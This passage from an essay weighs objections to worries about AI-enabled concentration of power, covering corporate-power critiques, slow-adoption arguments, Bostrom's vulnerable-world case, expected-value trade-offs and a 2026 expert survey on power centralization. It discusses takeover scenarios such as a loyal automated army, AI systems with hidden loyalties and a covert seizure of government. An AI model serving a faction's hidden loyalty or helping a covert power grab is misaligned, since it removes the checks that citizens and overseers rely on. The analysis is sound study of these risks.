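A critic can answer that nobody has built machines that could replace everyone a ruler depends on. Until someone does, AI only reduces the number of people a ruler needs, as the telegraph and the machine gun did, so the difference is one of degree. This seems right about the present, but it is not very reassuring, because the last essential workers would lose their leverage gradually, and perhaps nobody would notice when they had too little left to restrain the ruler.

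### The view that it is ordinary corporate power

The AI Now Institute argued in *Artificial Power* (2025) that the power of AI companies is already a problem, whether or not AGI arrives. In its view, predictions of AGI help these companies win public money and avoid regulation. It recommends familiar political tools, including competition law, labour organising, privacy rules and local campaigns against harmful data centres.

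In New Left Review, Leonardo Impett similarly complains that Tegmark's *Life 3.0* contains more about the structure of the Milky Way than about how machine-learning systems work, and even less about their role in global capitalism. He also notes that wealthy industrialists are among those who warn about superintelligent machines.

Much of the evidence supports this view. Shell companies, campaign donations and control over services that others need all predate advanced AI. In 2026 the United States made a political decision that made it easier to hide a company's owner, and it could reverse that decision without settling anything about superintelligence. The view's remedies would also be useful even if the more dramatic predictions were wrong.

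The main weakness of treating this risk as familiar politics is that familiar politics relies on votes, strikes and courts, which AI might weaken. Predictions about AI therefore matter for deciding when to act, even if the remedies are old. Corporate power is also only part of the problem. A government could break up an AI company and still build a loyal automated army, and 80,000 Hours warns that more official control over AI companies could make it easier for officials to seize power. Still, a country could easily have both competition law and audits for hidden loyalties.

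### The view that slow adoption will keep power spread

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electric motors, because owners first had to rearrange buildings designed around a central steam engine. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades for similar reasons. A company can build a model quickly, but hospitals, banks and armies have to test it, change their procedures, train their staff and decide who is liable for mistakes. Meanwhile, rivals can catch up and lawmakers can respond.

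They also conclude that attempts to keep AI in a few trusted hands would create the concentration of power that people fear, so they prefer many developers and many independent defences. The quick turnover among the leading models is consistent with this view. 80,000 Hours accepts several reasons why power might stay spread out, including that AI might not speed up AI research much. People who already have power, including voters and the press, would also resist newcomers if they could tell what was happening.

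But average adoption may be the wrong measure. A hospital might take ten years to adopt a model that its developer uses on the first day. If that developer automated its own research, or one army automated quickly in a crisis, everyone else's caution would give little protection. Slow institutions are also slow to respond, and a government department that avoids AI out of caution may, as a result, fail to understand what a company is doing with it.

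Narayanan and Kapoor have since conceded part of this. They wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with several contributors to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. In it, both sides agree that AI would stop being a normal technology if someone built and deployed a strong form of AGI. They also agree that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one. They therefore disagree mainly about how likely such an event is, and much less about how dangerous it would be.

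### The view that some concentration is a fair price

Competition has dangers of its own. Companies that race each other may skip safety tests, and if many people have powerful AI, one of them might use it to make a biological weapon. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that a single developer would have less reason to hurry, and that a world under one power would have no wars between great powers.

Nick Bostrom explored the extreme case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that destroys civilisation by default. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb in a kitchen, for example, perhaps only very strong policing could prevent disaster. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a critical essay, reads him as arguing for more state power and global surveillance. A commenter on the essay's Effective Altruism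 Forum post objects that Bostrom analyses such measures without recommending them as a general cure, and adds that vaccines or protective equipment might deal with some of the same dangers.

The philosopher Michael Huemer (2020) uses a calculation to explain why people might accept large sacrifices for safety. He supposes that humanity could last another million years, with 8 billion people alive at a time and lives of 80 years. That makes 100 trillion future lives, so even a one-in-a-million risk of extinction means an expected loss of 100 million lives.

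The same reasoning makes permanent tyranny look terrible, since it would also affect those 100 trillion lives. Suppose a world government would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point and, as Caplan guesses, raise the chance of lasting totalitarian rule from 0.1% to 25%. The exchange is then worthwhile only if such rule is less than about 4% as bad as extinction. If the government lowered the risk of extinction by 20 points instead, that threshold would be about 80%. People who agree on the method can therefore reach opposite conclusions if they estimate the inputs differently, and nobody knows the inputs well.

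80,000 Hours mentions reasons why concentrated power might be tolerable. Rulers who felt completely secure would have less need for censorship or torture, and AI might make even powerless people very rich. But secure rulers could still act from spite or fanaticism, and nobody could stop them. The struggle to become the single power might also cause the reckless racing that concentration was supposed to prevent. Limited concentration, such as restricting access to a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, is easier to defend. Those restrictions don't require one company or government to control everything else.

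### What 272 experts thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts in 37 countries, who rated 24 risks from AI. The survey ran in three rounds from September to November 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5).

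The experts rated the severity of power centralization at 3.47 out of 5 on average, just below the highest score of 3.49, which three risks shared. On average, they gave it an 18% chance (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%) of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies took no new measures specific to AI, and an 11% chance with practical, cost-effective measures. When the researchers asked all the experts for their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included power centralization, which put it second after weapons and cyberattacks.

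The definition of "catastrophic" was broad. More than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss qualified, and the latter is under 0.1% of a year's world output. The researchers had planned a threshold of $10 billion but raised it because some AI risks already cause more damage than that each year. "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in" also counted, so one expert might have imagined a permanent dictatorship and another a costly monopoly. Even with the practical measures, all 24 risks received at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, which suggests the threshold was fairly easy to reach.

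The panel may also have been unusually worried. Some experts nominated themselves, and each rated severity only for risks within their own expertise. Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting. They also found more disagreement about power centralization than about risks such as cybercrime, where past cases give some guidance. The results are therefore better evidence that specialists take the problem seriously than that its probability is 18%.

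The experts received an even broader definition, in which AI concentrates power and resources in certain groups, especially those with powerful AI systems, "leading to inequitable distribution of benefits and increased societal inequality". An expert who expected a few companies to grow much richer, openly and legally, could reasonably have given a high score. The definition didn't mention secrecy, an unlawful seizure of power or irreversibility. To measure the chance of a covert takeover, the researchers would have had to ask whether a small group would gain control of a major government or most of the world's economy before anyone able to stop it knew who was responsible.
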